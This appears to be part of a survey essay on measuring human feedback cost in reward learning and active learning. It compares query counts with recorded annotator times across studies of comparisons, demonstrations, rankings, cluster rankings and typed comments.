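Metz and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of feedback types, in ten environments. Six involve simulated bodies learning to run, hop or swim, three involve driving, and in one a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. Besides ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, they simulated two types that describe situations rather than whole runs. A *description* is a numerical score for how good a certain kind of action is in a certain kind of situation, and a *descriptive preference* is a judgment of which of two such combinations is better.

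They matched the feedback types by dataset size, using 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps or 10,000 descriptions. The types are still not quite equal by this count, since a comparison uses two segments and a rating uses one. A person would need 8 to 14 hours to answer 10,000 comparisons at Christiano and colleagues' 3 to 5 seconds per answer.

With error-free answers, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best in the swimming task. Several types of feedback matched the expert agents in three of the environments, but in some others all of them did much worse than training on the true reward. Metz and colleagues conclude that other types can match or beat comparisons, which many researchers had assumed were best.

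The success of descriptions depends a lot on how the program makes them. It sorts all the recorded moments into 10,000 groups and reports the average true reward in each group. With up to 500,000 moments, each description averages the true reward of up to about 50. The result is an exact number, while a rating is a whole number from 1 to 10, so descriptions come close to giving away the true reward. A person would have to put a number on the average of many body positions and movements, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such feedback from people would be difficult. Descriptions therefore do best at equal numbers of queries even though they might be the hardest type for a real annotator to provide.

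The program uses the same expert recordings for demonstrations and corrections. Any difference in their results therefore comes from what the learner compares the recording with (the flawed original or random behaviour), so we can learn little from it about which task suits people better.

All the feedback types share one noise setting, which shifts the underlying rewards by random amounts in proportion to the range of rewards. A comparison changes only if the shift reverses the order of its two runs, so pairs with similar rewards flip more often. For demonstrations, Metz and colleagues disturb the recorded positions and actions instead. Under noise, descriptions kept the most agreement with the true reward, while ratings and comparisons lost more. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agent, especially with corrections.

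Using the same setting for every type of feedback keeps the experiment simple, but it assumes that people are about equally unreliable at giving each type. Metz and colleagues call for studies with people to find suitable values for each one. They also warn that their simulated comparisons may contain too few errors, because people sometimes click the wrong button on an easy pair.

The ranking can also change with the learner. An early trial on one running task replaced single reward models with groups of models and averaged their predictions. Agents that learned from comparisons and descriptions improved to the level of an agent trained on the true reward, while those that learned from ratings, demonstrations and corrections got worse. Callaghan found that the form of the learned reward function affects how often a learner requests each type of feedback. A gain ratio measured in simulation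 therefore depends on the learner as well as the feedback.

### A fixed budget with unequal counts

Baur and colleagues say they use the same number of samples for each feedback type, but the numbers they list differ widely. In Lunar Lander, the learner receives 256 comparisons, 256 ratings and 256 emergency stops, but only 32 demonstrations. In three small grid worlds, it receives 64 comparisons and one demonstration. These settings in effect count one demonstration as 8 comparisons in Lunar Lander and as 64 in the grid worlds.

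The Lunar Lander result is more useful for questions of time because the counts are unequal. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100, 32 demonstrations gave a score of 115.7 and 256 comparisons gave 47.5. By the cost-ratio threshold, demonstrations would stay ahead in human time unless a demonstration took more than eight times as long as a comparison. This favours demonstrations fairly strongly, provided that real pilots can fly as well as the simulated one.

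The grid worlds show no such consistent advantage. One demonstration scored higher than 64 comparisons in two of them (80.4 to 59.2 and 95.0 to 80.0) but lower in the third (46.5 to 78.3). The number of comparisons that one demonstration is worth therefore varies by task, even with the same learner and the same simulated annotator.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Query counts are a more reliable measure of human cost when every query has the same form. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compares ways of choosing pairs for the kind of training used on language models. The usual baseline picks pairs at random and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the answers. The paper's own method, Swiss InfoGain, borrows from chess tournaments, working in rounds and pairing items predicted to be closely matched.

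Swiss InfoGain is presented as a way to save human effort, but its budget is measured in comparisons. The experiment involves no people and no language model. A program gives each of 100 items a hidden quality score and decides each comparison by chance, with the better item more likely to win. Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the baseline needed more than 17,500 to beat it, a saving of about 86%. In an earlier test, it also gave the most accurate scores of the methods limited to about 550 comparisons.

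People may well take longer to choose between two nearly equal answers than between a good one and a bad one, so the preference for close contests could add time that a count of comparisons doesn't measure. But the saving at this budget is sevenfold, so the close pairs would have to take seven times as long on average to cancel it out.

Swiss InfoGain may be less reliable when people make errors. It treats a pair as most informative when it can't predict the winner, and this includes pairs that people can't tell apart, such as the self-driving car's two speeds. It also needs the answers from one round before it can prepare the next, whereas a laboratory can prepare random pairs in advance. A count of comparisons leaves out any time annotators spend waiting between rounds.

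### What tests with volunteers add

Some researchers follow their simulations with a small test on people. Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to compare clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window, and the new method again learned faster than the existing one. The volunteers answered 400 queries, while the program answered 5,000 in the main robot-arm experiments. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 400 answers take 20 to 33 minutes and 5,000 take 4 to 7 hours, which means that many query budgets used in simulation are larger than a volunteer would tolerate.

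This is good evidence that the method can work with human answers, but the volunteers had help. The screen showed each clip's total reward above the video as a rough guide, and the experimenters asked the volunteers to avoid ties. A volunteer who was unsure could follow the numbers. The test therefore provides little evidence of how often people would err if they judged the videos on their own, and that error rate is needed to correct a simulated count.

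Callaghan's in-person study gives more support for using simulated annotators. The learner chose among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes/no judgements, and its progress and choices largely resembled those in simulated sessions. But the study was designed to compare forms of reward function, so it does not establish which type of feedback makes the best use of a person's time.

### What a simulated annotator leaves out

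**Time.** Equal query counts favour the types that take longest per answer, such as demonstrations, corrections and rankings of many runs.

Fitzgerald and colleagues note that a poor demonstration may still complete the task, whereas a mistaken yes/no answer gives the learner the opposite of what the person meant. Error-free simulation would therefore overstate how well yes/no questions perform. Baur and colleagues' results suggest that errors can also hurt demonstrations. In a grid world with a cliff, they made annotators less reliable than the learner assumed. The score from demonstrations fell from 80.4 to 15.0 and the score from comparisons fell from 59.2 to 46.9, which reversed the ranking with no change in the number of queries. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just ten runs with wide margins of error, and the errors in demonstrations and comparisons may not be equally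 severe.

**Skipped questions and failed attempts.** Metz and colleagues' program drops close pairs and failed corrections without counting them. A person has to watch a pair to learn that it is close, and may crash several times before producing a better landing. Leaving out this effort favours comparisons and corrections over ratings, because a person can rate almost any run.

Simulated annotators don't get tired, so the quality of their answers doesn't drop over thousands of queries. This favours feedback types that need many answers, such as comparisons, but also those that demand intense concentration, such as demonstrations. Simulation alone can't show which effect is larger.

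The expert agents in Metz and colleagues' simulation can already perform the task, so the simulation doesn't count the training a person might need. This omission favours demonstrations. Practice can also make people faster and more accurate, so a simulation based on beginners' errors would be unfair to feedback types that take longer to master.

### The case for counting queries

The best argument for query counts is still that they don't depend on the interface. If a laboratory starts playing two landings side by side instead of one after the other, its old timings become obsolete, but its query counts remain valid. On this view, adding annotation times to the simulation would only mix a lasting result with one that holds for a particular interface.

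The argument is convincing when every query is a comparison of similar difficulty. It is weaker when comparing different types of feedback, because the interface can change the answers as well as their speed. The length of a clip affects how much the learner gains from a comparison, and showing a reward total on the screen affects which clip a volunteer picks. So a laboratory can't always take a gain ratio from simulated annotators and combine it with answer times from its own annotators as if the two were independent.

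Experimenters can make their counts much more useful by reporting how many answers of each type the learner needs to reach several levels of accuracy, at several rates of human error. A laboratory could then find the error rate closest to its own annotators' and multiply the counts by its own time or wage per answer. It couldn't do this with a single ranking of the feedback types after a fixed number of queries, whether 20 or 10,000.

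## Recorded answer times applied to simulated annotators

An experimenter can keep the speed of simulation and still count seconds. A group of people first answers a sample of queries against the clock. The experimenter turns their times into a rule that predicts how long any query takes. The learner then trains on simulated answers, and each answer adds its predicted time to a running total:

$$T = t(q_1) + t(q_2) + \dots + t(q_n)$$

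Here *t*(*q*) is the predicted time for query *q*, and *T* replaces the number of queries on the horizontal axis of the learning curve. Volunteers might spend an afternoon comparing landings and flying some themselves, and the laboratory could then run hundreds of simulated experiments without taking more of their time.

If the rule gives every comparison the same time, measuring the axis in time only stretches the curve. If the time varies from query to query, the curve also changes shape, and two ways of choosing comparisons can switch rank even though both ask for the same type of feedback.

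### Origins in text labelling

The method grew out of *active learning*, in which a program chooses which examples people label next. In *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008) showed that the best way to choose examples depends on how the experimenter counts cost. Their program learned to tag the words of newspaper sentences as nouns, verbs and so on. It suggested tags for each new sentence, and the annotator corrected the wrong ones.

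They compared random selection with three rules, which pick the longest sentence, the sentence with the most uncertain tags, or the sentence on which a committee of three taggers disagrees most. They then plotted the results against three measures of cost.

| What the project pays for | Best rule | Picking the longest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Each sentence | Uncertainty, just ahead of the committee | Does fairly well |
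| Each word | Committee | Worse than random |
| Each corrected tag | Random, by a small margin | Worse than random |

When a project pays a flat fee per sentence, long sentences are a bargain, because forty words cost no more than five. Paying by the word removes this advantage. Paying by the correction makes all three rules more expensive, since they tend to pick sentences with many wrong tags.

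Most annotators work by the hour, so Haertel and colleagues also needed a formula for time. They took it from Ringger, Carmen and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Machine-Assisted Corpus Annotation through a User Study*, who had timed annotators of varied skill over the web as they corrected suggested tags. For a sentence of *l* words with *c* wrong tags, the formula gives

$$t = 3.795\,l + 5.387\,c + 12.57 \text{ seconds}.$$

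A 25-word sentence with two wrong tags takes about 118 seconds. Length accounts for 95 of them and the corrections for only 11.

Random selection takes the least annotation time while the tagger is still inaccurate, and picking the most uncertain sentence saves time only once accuracy reaches about 91%. The best method overall divides an uncertainty score by the length of the sentence. It needed 77% fewer hours than random selection to reach 96.5% accuracy.

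The formula explains only about 18% of the variation in people's times. Over hundreds of sentences, its overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out, unless the program keeps selecting sentences that take longer than the formula predicts. This is a real risk here, because the program selects uncertain sentences and the formula's estimates depend mainly on length. If uncertain sentences are also harder for people, the true saving is smaller than 77%.

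### Replaying each sentence's own time

An experimenter can avoid this problem by recording how long every item takes and looking up the time whenever the program selects that item. Tomanek and Hahn built a collection of text for this purpose in *Annotation Time Stamps*. Two linguistics students marked the names of people, places and organisations in 3,113 sentences from articles about plane crashes. They saw one highlighted sentence at a time, in shuffled order, and answered with keyboard shortcuts so that the recorded times would mostly reflect deciding rather than clicking. They worked without interruptions in blocks of 100 sentences and were told not to go on for too long, so their times are those of rested, undistracted annotators.

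The students averaged roughly 4.5 to 6 seconds per sentence, depending on the block. They also marked noun phrases separately. In one block of noun phrases, a student's times ranged from 0.54 to 10.2 seconds and averaged 1.37. Both students tended to be slower and less accurate on the same blocks, so the variation seems to come mostly from the text.

Tomanek and Hahn then simulated a learner that selects the sentences for which its predictions are least certain, and used one student's recorded times to calculate how long the annotation would take. They repeated this 20 times and measured accuracy with the F-score, which combines the share of names found with the share of reported names that are correct.

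| Cost of reaching an F-score of 89% | Random selection | Active learning | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and punctuation marks | 60,015 | 32,513 | 46% |
| Seconds | about 13,000 | 8,728 | 33% |

Active learning still wins, but by less, because the selected sentences were roughly a quarter slower to mark per word. Dividing the seconds by the words gives about 0.27 seconds per word for those sentences, against 0.22 for random ones. A formula based only on length would not account for this difference. Tomanek and Hahn cite a 2005 study by Ben Hachey, Beatrice Alex and Markus Becker that found the same pattern. In *A Cognitive Cost Model of Annotations Based on Eye-Tracking Data*, Tomanek, Hahn and colleagues (2010) list Burr Settles, Mark Craven and Lewis Friedland (2008) among the studies that contradict the usual assumption of a uniform cost per item.

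The time a comparison takes can also depend on how close the two options are. Xing analysed data that Tavares and colleagues had collected on a perceptual task, in which the experimenter set the true gap between two options. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were equal and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. An algorithm that selects close pairs might therefore need up to 1.6 times as much annotator time per comparison as one that selects only easy pairs. That is far below the factor of seven needed to cancel the saving from Swiss InfoGain, the tournament method described earlier. But this task was a quick visual judgement, and the extra time for a close pair could be larger when someone is comparing two long answers to a medical question.

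Reading time may not follow length when people compare texts. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses annotators' response times to estimate how strongly they prefer one text over another. Response time was a weak signal in its data, and grouping the texts by length hardly helped. One suggested reason is that annotators skim or skip parts of longer texts. If so, a formula like the one for tagging, where every word needs a decision, could overestimate the time spent on long texts.

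Replaying recorded times works well for newspaper sentences because the collection is fixed before learning starts. In reward learning, the agent keeps producing new behaviour, so a comparison of two new landings, for example, has no recorded time. The experimenter has to use a formula or an average instead.

### Using time to select the query

Once each item has a recorded time, an algorithm can also use that time to choose which items to ask about. In *A Comparison of Models for Cost-Sensitive Active Learning*, Tomanek and Hahn (2010) tried three ways of doing this on the same collection. The first excluded sentences whose time exceeded a maximum, the second combined each sentence's rank for usefulness with its rank for speed, and the third divided a usefulness score by the time.

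At first, dividing each sentence's score by its labeling time gave worse results than random selection. The cause was the score, 1 minus the probability of the most likely set of labels, which ranks sentences sensibly but isn't proportional to their benefit. Suppose one sentence scores 0.50 and takes 2 seconds to label, while another scores 0.99 and takes 6. Division selects the first, at 0.25 per second against 0.165, even if the program would learn thousands of times as much from the second.

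Tomanek and Hahn corrected the scale by replacing the score *u* with $e^{20u}$, after which dividing by time worked better than ignoring it. They suggest that the same problem explains why Settles and colleagues, who also divided a confidence score by time, often did worse than if they had ignored time. Information gain in bits avoids the problem in principle, since each bit halves the remaining uncertainty, but an algorithm that uses another score in place of information gain may still have it.

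In their final test, random selection needed more than 6,060 seconds to reach an F-score of 85%. Active learning with the corrected division needed 3,410 seconds, 44% less. Labelling only the uncertain words of each selected sentence reduced the time to 2,806 seconds, 54% less than random selection. In an earlier paper, Tomanek and Hahn had reported that labelling only the uncertain words saved over 80% when they counted words instead of seconds. The two experiments differ in other ways, but we would expect a smaller saving in seconds if people still have to read a sentence to label one word in it.

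A real project would probably save less than this, because the algorithm looked up each sentence's true time before anyone had annotated it, which is possible only in a replay. Tomanek and Hahn say that a real project would have to estimate the times in advance. In the 2015 experiment by Haertel and colleagues, described earlier, using estimated costs turned a method that beat random selection into one that did much worse. However, the small size of the collection may have reduced the savings. Using time to select sentences helped only in the early rounds, because the collection soon ran out of sentences that were both useful and quick. A larger collection would take longer to run out of them.

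### Fast and slow annotators

Times recorded from two trained students can show how annotation time varies between sentences but not how much it varies between people. Tomanek and colleagues tested 20 students with no annotation experience, who each labelled the names in the same 80 highlighted phrases while a device tracked their eyes. The fastest student averaged 3.6 seconds per phrase and the slowest 18.9, about five times as long.

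The difficulty of the phrase mattered nearly as much. Phrases with simple grammar and common words took about 4 seconds, while those with complex grammar and rare words took about 14. Surrounding text made little difference because many participants didn't look at it. Participants who saw the whole article averaged 9.2 seconds and those who saw only the sentence averaged 8.6, a gap small enough to be chance. Eye tracking showed that only about a third of participants looked at the text above the sentence, and fewer looked at the text below.

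A fivefold spread between people doesn't necessarily make a comparison of feedback types unreliable. If the same people supply the times for both types, a slow participant tends to raise both averages, and their ratio may hardly change. If different people supply them, the ratio mixes the difference between the types with the difference between the groups. One of the two reward-learning examples below uses times from the same people for both types, and the other uses times from different people.

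### Labels, selections and rankings of words

*Beyond Labels*, by Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), uses recorded answer times to compare types of question. The learner is a classifier that sorts words into positive ones, such as "healthy", and negative ones, such as "scary". It does not learn a reward for an agent, but the mathematics is similar. The classifier scores each word by a weighted sum of 300 numbers that describe how people use the word, plus a constant. The chance that a person picks one of two words as the more positive follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

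The learner can use three types of query. For a *label*, the annotator says whether one word is positive or negative. For a *selection*, the annotator picks the most positive (or most negative) word in a set and labels it. For a *ranking*, the annotator orders the whole set and marks where the positive words end. A label can yield up to 1 bit. With four words, a selection has 8 possible answers and can yield up to 3 bits, while a ranking has 120 and can yield up to 6.9 bits.

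To measure cost, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recruited 101 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person answered 20 selection queries and 20 ranking queries, besides some easy questions that checked their attention. Half started with selections and half with rankings, so that practice with the task would not favour either type. The sets held two to eight words. After removing people who failed the checks, the researchers kept data from 83 participants for selections and 63 for rankings. For a set of *n* words, they fitted

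$$t_{\text{selection}} = 4.01 + 0.63\,n, \qquad t_{\text{ranking}} = -0.32 + 4.41\,n.$$

Each extra word in the set adds less than a second to a selection but more than four seconds to a ranking, so the ratio of their answer times depends heavily on the size of the set.

| Words in the set | Selection | Ranking | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 s | 8.5 s | 1.6 |
| 4 | 6.5 s | 17.3 s | 2.7 |
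| 8 | 9.1 s | 35.0 s | 3.9 |
| 10 (outside the timed range) | 10.3 s | 43.8 s | 4.2 |

The formulas predict individual answer times poorly. Set size explains 11% of the variation in selection times and 37% in ranking times, and a typical ranking takes about 11 seconds more or less than predicted. As with the tagging formula, these errors should mostly cancel out in a total unless the algorithm picks unusually slow queries. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues checked for this by timing queries from the start of learning, from around round 200 and from around round 1,000. After accounting for set size, they found no measurable difference in answer times between these stages. Tomanek and Hahn found otherwise with newspaper sentences, perhaps because short lists of single words vary less in difficulty.

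The learning itself used simulated answers. For each word, the program drew a score at random from a distribution based on stored human ratings, then labelled, selected or ranked the words by those scores. Multiplying the number of queries needed for 75% accuracy by the time per query gives the total human time:

| Query type | Queries to 75% accuracy | Time per query | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
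| Label | 1,310 | 4.37 s | 5,725 s (95 min) |
| Selection from four words | 468 | 6.5 s | 3,042 s (51 min) |
| Ranking of four words | 191 | 17.3 s | 3,304 s (55 min) |

Selection needs about two and a half times as many queries as ranking, but ranking takes about 9% more time overall. The cost-ratio threshold also slightly favors selection, since one ranking is worth 2.45 selections but takes 2.66 times as long. This margin is too small to settle which is better. Cutting the time per ranking from 17.3 seconds to 15.9 would produce a tie, and the paper gives the number of rankings as 196 in its text but 191 in its table.

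### The claim that ranking has the higher rate

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ranking has a higher information rate than selection at every set size. For sets of four words, this would require a ranking to yield more than 2.66 times as much information as a selection, but the ratio estimated from the query counts is 2.45.

The information rate uses an estimate of how much each answer reveals about all the classifier's weights, while the query counts measure how soon the classifier gets three-quarters of the words right. The researchers computed the information rate for a few early rounds and assumed that the ratio between query types stays constant, which their plots support. An answer can reveal something about the weights without changing how the classifier sorts many words, so the query counts are more direct evidence for someone who wants an accurate classifier.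 They don't show an advantage for ranking at this size.

### Larger sets

Changing the unit can also reverse the ranking of two queries of the same type. Choosing one word from a set of ten teaches the learner more per query than choosing from three, but less per second. Under the fitted formula, choosing from ten words takes 10.3 seconds and choosing from three takes 5.9, so the larger set must yield at least 1.75 times as much information to be worth the extra time. It yields less than that because each added word contributes less information than the one before. The predicted information rate for selections is highest with three words.

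For rankings, the predicted rate keeps rising up to ten words, the largest set considered, so Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recommend rankings of ten words for their interface. They report that choosing queries by information rate cuts learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone, but this figure depends on times that were not recorded.

No participant ranked more than eight words, so the time for ten is extrapolated from a straight line fitted to the recorded times. A curve that grows with the square of the set size fits those times almost as well, explaining 36% of the variation compared with the line's 37%. The two differ by at most 3 seconds over the set sizes that were timed, but at ten words the line gives 44 seconds and the curve gives 52. If the curve is right, ranking ten words takes 18% longer than the paper's estimate.

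The study included no label queries either. The 4.37-second figure matches the average of the two fitted formulas for a set of one word, which is again outside the timed range. If a label took 1.9 seconds, labels alone would be about as quick as the method that saves 57%. A time that short is possible, since one of the two students in Tomanek and Hahn's study averaged 1.37 seconds on a block of noun phrases. But that student had practice and keyboard shortcuts, and most of the noun phrases contained no name.

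Martín-Urcelay and colleagues show that the best query depends on the interface. When they replace the fitted formulas with a different set of answer times, the best query changes from ranking ten words to choosing between two.

The material could cause a similar change. Reading a word takes almost no time, but someone who selects or ranks four landings has to watch all four. Suppose that each item took 10 seconds longer to view than a word and that the query counts stayed the same. A label would take 14.4 seconds, a selection 46.5 and a ranking 57.3. Reaching the same accuracy would then take about 3.0 hours of ranking, 5.2 hours of labelling or 6.0 hours of selecting. Selection would fall from first place to last because the annotator would watch four landings and report on only one. An extra quarter of a second of viewing time per item would be enough to put ranking ahead of selection.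 The query counts for landings could be quite different, but the answer times for words still wouldn't apply to landings.

### Ranking clusters of states

Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, apply recorded times to learning an agent's reward. Their method lets an annotator judge many moments from the agent's practice at once. The computer shows 2,000 moments as dots on a map, with similar moments close together, and hovering over a dot shows a picture of that moment. The annotator circles several clusters, each made up of dots that seem about equally good, then ranks the clusters.

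The program turns the ranking into comparisons by assuming that every moment in a higher cluster beats every moment in a lower one. With *M* clusters of *S* moments each, this produces

$$\frac{M(M-1)}{2}\,S^2$$

comparisons. Five clusters of 50 moments would give 25,000. A count-matched comparison makes little sense here, because we could call that one query or 25,000. Many of the comparisons are also nearly identical, and Zhang and colleagues don't expect the saving in human time to be anywhere near that large. They therefore plot performance against seconds.

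They tested the method on three simulated robots, using goals they had invented. An arm had to reach a fixed point, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah had to stand on its head, and a swimmer had to curl into a horseshoe. A program simulated the annotator for both feedback types. It always answered ordinary comparisons of single moments correctly, but for cluster rankings it grouped nearby dots, which put some moments in the wrong cluster.

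Ranking clusters was much faster than making comparisons for two of the robots. With cluster rankings, the arm needed 1,330 seconds of human time to match the best performance it reached with comparisons, which took 3,345 seconds. For HalfCheetah, the times were 1,800 seconds with cluster rankings and 12,489 seconds with comparisons. The swimmer quickly learned to curl up with both types of feedback, so neither had an advantage there.

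Zhang and colleagues assumed that each comparison takes 3 seconds instead of timing any. That is the lower end of the range that Christiano and colleagues recorded for short video clips. Dividing the total times for comparisons by 3 gives the number of comparisons. Dividing the time for cluster rankings by that number gives the time per comparison at which the two types of feedback would take equally long.

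| Robot | Comparisons needed | Total at 3 s each | Time for cluster rankings | Tie if a comparison takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 1,115 | 3,345 s | 1,330 s | 1.19 s |
| HalfCheetah | 4,163 | 12,489 s | 1,800 s | 0.43 s |

For the arm, ordinary comparisons would be faster only if people could compare two pictures in less than about 1.2 seconds, which seems unlikely. People in the perceptual task that Xing analysed took 1.4 seconds on average even when the gap between the options was largest, and Christiano and colleagues found that still moments are only slightly quicker to compare than short clips. For HalfCheetah, a comparison would have to take less than half a second, which hardly leaves time to see both pictures.

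The time for cluster rankings is the less reliable of the two times in the calculation. One person timed their own work over a few rounds, and the researchers used the average. If a typical annotator took 2.5 times as long, the arm's advantage would vanish. This is quite possible given the fivefold spread among Tomanek and colleagues' students, especially for someone who has never seen such a map. Smaller errors in both times could also reverse the arm result. At 2 seconds per comparison, it would reverse if annotators took 1.7 times as long to rank clusters. HalfCheetah's result is much safer, since at 3 seconds per comparison annotators would have to take almost seven times as long to reverse it.

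The baseline received perfect answers, whereas the cluster rankings contained mistakes. But it compared single moments, and Christiano and colleagues' learner had learned less from those than from clips, so a baseline that compared clips might have performed better. The advantage of clips may have been small here, because Zhang and colleagues chose goals that a single frame can show, such as the runner standing on its head.

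### Times from people, answers from a program

All these calculations treat an answer and the time it takes as separable. Recorded times measure how long people take to answer, but not whether they answer as the simulation does. If people give worse answers than the simulation, the learner needs more answers, and multiplying the simulated count by an accurate time per answer underestimates the total time.

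Speed and accuracy also depend on each other. Tomanek and colleagues told their participants to put accuracy before speed, and promised cinema vouchers to the three most accurate. Participants told to hurry would presumably have answered faster and made more mistakes. A simulation that combines hurried people's times with careful people's answers therefore doesn't represent any real annotator.

People take longer and make more errors on difficult items. In the eye-tracking study, participants mislabelled about 3% to 8% of the possible names in the easiest phrases and more than 22% in the hardest, which also took over three times as long. An algorithm that prefers hard queries would therefore get slower and less reliable answers. A formula for time accounts only for the slower answers, unless the simulated annotator also makes more mistakes on hard queries.

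The attention checks in *Beyond Labels* suggest that errors can also differ between types of query. The researchers excluded participants from the data for a query type if they missed any of its five easy questions, such as one about "amazing" and "rejection". This removed 18% of the 101 participants from the selection data and 38% from the ranking data. Ranking two words and marking the boundary allows six possible answers, while a selection allows four, so ranking leaves more ways to make a mistake. Yet the simulated annotator draws each word's score the same way for both types and never misplaces a word or the boundary by accident.

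The removed participants also spent time answering. If a project had to discard the same shares of people, and those people worked as fast as the others, each usable selection would take 7.9 seconds of human time and each usable ranking 27.7. The totals for 75% accuracy would rise to about 3,700 seconds for selection and 5,300 for ranking, so they would no longer be nearly tied. Removing everyone who makes one mistake is strict, and a real project might keep most of their answers. The learner would then have to train on some errors, which the simulation leaves out.

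Researchers who run a timing study can check part of this with little extra work, because they collect participants' answers as well as their times. They can compare people's rankings with the ones the program would have given for the same words, then use the difference to set the error rate for each type of feedback before running the simulation.

Zhang and colleagues tested the answers more directly by having a real person rank clusters for the arm and the swimmer. The resulting agents did about as well as those trained on simulated rankings, or better, so the simulated cluster rankings do not seem to have been unrealistically good. The test covered only three runs per robot and left out HalfCheetah, which would have taken too much of the person's time. It also did not cover comparison feedback. The largest reported saving, nearly sevenfold, therefore comes from comparing two simulated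 annotators. The answer times for one came from a person timing their own work, and those for the other came from a different experiment.

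## Studies that timed real people

When real people train the learner, each answer and the time it took come from the same person. This avoids the mismatch between recorded times and simulated answers. But people's time is expensive, so most of these studies are small, and some had only one or two annotators.

A study that gives real people equal numbers of queries for each feedback type shows which type teaches the learner more per query. If the researchers also record the time per answer, they may be able to compare the types per second. A type that does better after 20 queries and is also quicker to answer is better per query and per second. If it does better but takes longer to answer, the comparison per second depends on how the other type would have done with more queries, which an experiment that stops both at 20 does not measure.

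A study that compares types of feedback at equal time shows directly which type is more useful per hour of human work, but only for that interface and for people who work at about the same speed as the participants. Another laboratory can adapt the result only if the researchers also report how many answers of each type people gave in that time.

### Richer questions without answer times

Two studies tested whether it is worth asking people for more than a choice between two runs, using the same number of questions for each type of feedback. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) taught a simulated car its user's preferred driving style. Ten participants answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with a second question about which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for their preference. A plain comparison yields at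 most 1 bit, while a comparison with the feature question has 14 possible answers and can yield up to 3.8 bits.

Participants then saw how the car would drive in ten test situations after learning from each type of query. They chose the driving learned from the richer queries 74% of the time.

Basu and colleagues report no answer times. Each of their richer queries contains two questions, so 20 of them may take much longer than 20 plain comparisons. But the second question is about two runs the participant has already watched, so it probably doesn't double the time.

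People may also compare more reliably when they have to name a feature. In a pilot study, the estimated reliability β was 5.65 with feature questions and 1.6 without them. By the earlier 1/β² rule, one comparison with a feature question would be worth about 12 plain ones if the runs were equally far apart in value. But the pilot had only a few participants, and when the algorithm could ask about features, it also selected more pairs of runs that differed in only a few respects. The advantage would probably hold if both methods took the same total time, but confirming this would require showing the same people perhaps 30 or 40 plain comparisons.

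Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people videos of a robot serving a drink and asked how much they preferred one run to another. Participants answered with either a 21-position slider or three buttons (the first run, the second, or about equal). Eighteen people took part in the first experiment and 14 in the second, with 10 queries per method.

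The reward models trained on slider answers were much better at predicting how the same people would answer further questions, but participants didn't clearly prefer the resulting behaviour. When the program picked the videos at random, participants rated the robot's final behaviour 3.6 out of 5 after slider answers and 3.9 after button answers. When it picked the most informative videos, the ratings were 4.5 after slider answers and 4.2 after button answers. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

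Wilde and colleagues don't report answer times either, but their simulations of a driving task suggest how much slower the slider could be and still save time. Ten slider answers recovered the true reward weights about as well as 20 button answers (0.81 against 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match), and in both cases the car earned 98% of the possible reward. The slider would therefore save time unless each query took about twice as long. A difference that large seems unlikely, because people watch the same two videos with both methods. If watching took 20 seconds and pressing a button took 2, a participant would have to spend 24 seconds positioning the slider for the two methods to take the same total time.

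These simulations may overstate the slider's advantage. They assume that people place it with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the researchers' pilot with three people suggested 0.35. Even so, the slider would probably predict a person's preferences better at equal time. If the only goal is to serve the drink well, the study found no clear advantage that could justify any extra time.

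### Typed comments that took less time than comparisons

*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same number of queries for each type of feedback and also recorded the time. A real robot arm in a kitchen set had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. For a comparison, participants watched two movements and picked the better one. For a comment, they watched one movement and typed how it should change, such as "move farther from the stove". Ten people gave 20 answers of each type. Five started with comparisons and five with comments.

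After every five answers, participants rated the movement the learner ranked highest at that point. Over the whole session, they gave higher ratings when the robot learned from comments. Comments also took 11.3% less time per query on average, including typing, so 22 or 23 comments would have fit in the time needed for 20 comparisons. Comments therefore did better whether we count queries or seconds, and we don't need to know how the robot would have done with more comparisons.

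How much time comments save depends on how long the movements last. A participant who comments doesn't have to watch a second movement but does have to type a sentence. With the one- to two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used, a whole comparison took only 3 to 5 seconds, and few people can type a useful sentence that quickly. Comments would then take longer than comparisons, and the ranking would depend on how much more the learner gained from each comment. Hirota and colleagues expect that letting people speak instead of type would save more time.

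The 11.3% also leaves out the preparation. The researchers recorded 321 robot runs and prepared 496 sentences to teach the program how words relate to movements. The program can use only comments about objects that appeared in this preparation, so a new kitchen might require more recordings.

Nine of the ten participants were satisfied with the time efficiency of comments, and only one was satisfied with that of comparisons. However, more participants found comparisons convenient (eight) than found comments convenient (six).

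### Labels and comparisons on a time axis

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* plots the learner's performance against feedback time in a racing game, where a car should cover as much new track as possible without driving onto the grass. A person first drives in a learned simulator, and the program cuts the recordings into clips. The person then labels each moment of a clip as good, neutral or unsafe, or compares two clips by watching both and picking the better one.

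The researchers tested three kinds of comparison. In the simplest, the person picks a winner or skips the pair. The second also allows ties. The third, called DROPJ, adds a safety reason, so the person says whether each clip is safe and states a preference only if both are.

The paper doesn't give the number of participants. It mentions only an original labeller and a second person who repeated part of the work. The table shows the original labeller's average times and how many answers fit into 20 and 40 minutes at that speed.

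| Feedback type | Seconds per query | Queries in 20 minutes | Queries in 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for one moment | 1.66 | 723 | 1,446 |
| Comparison | 7.09 | 169 | 339 |
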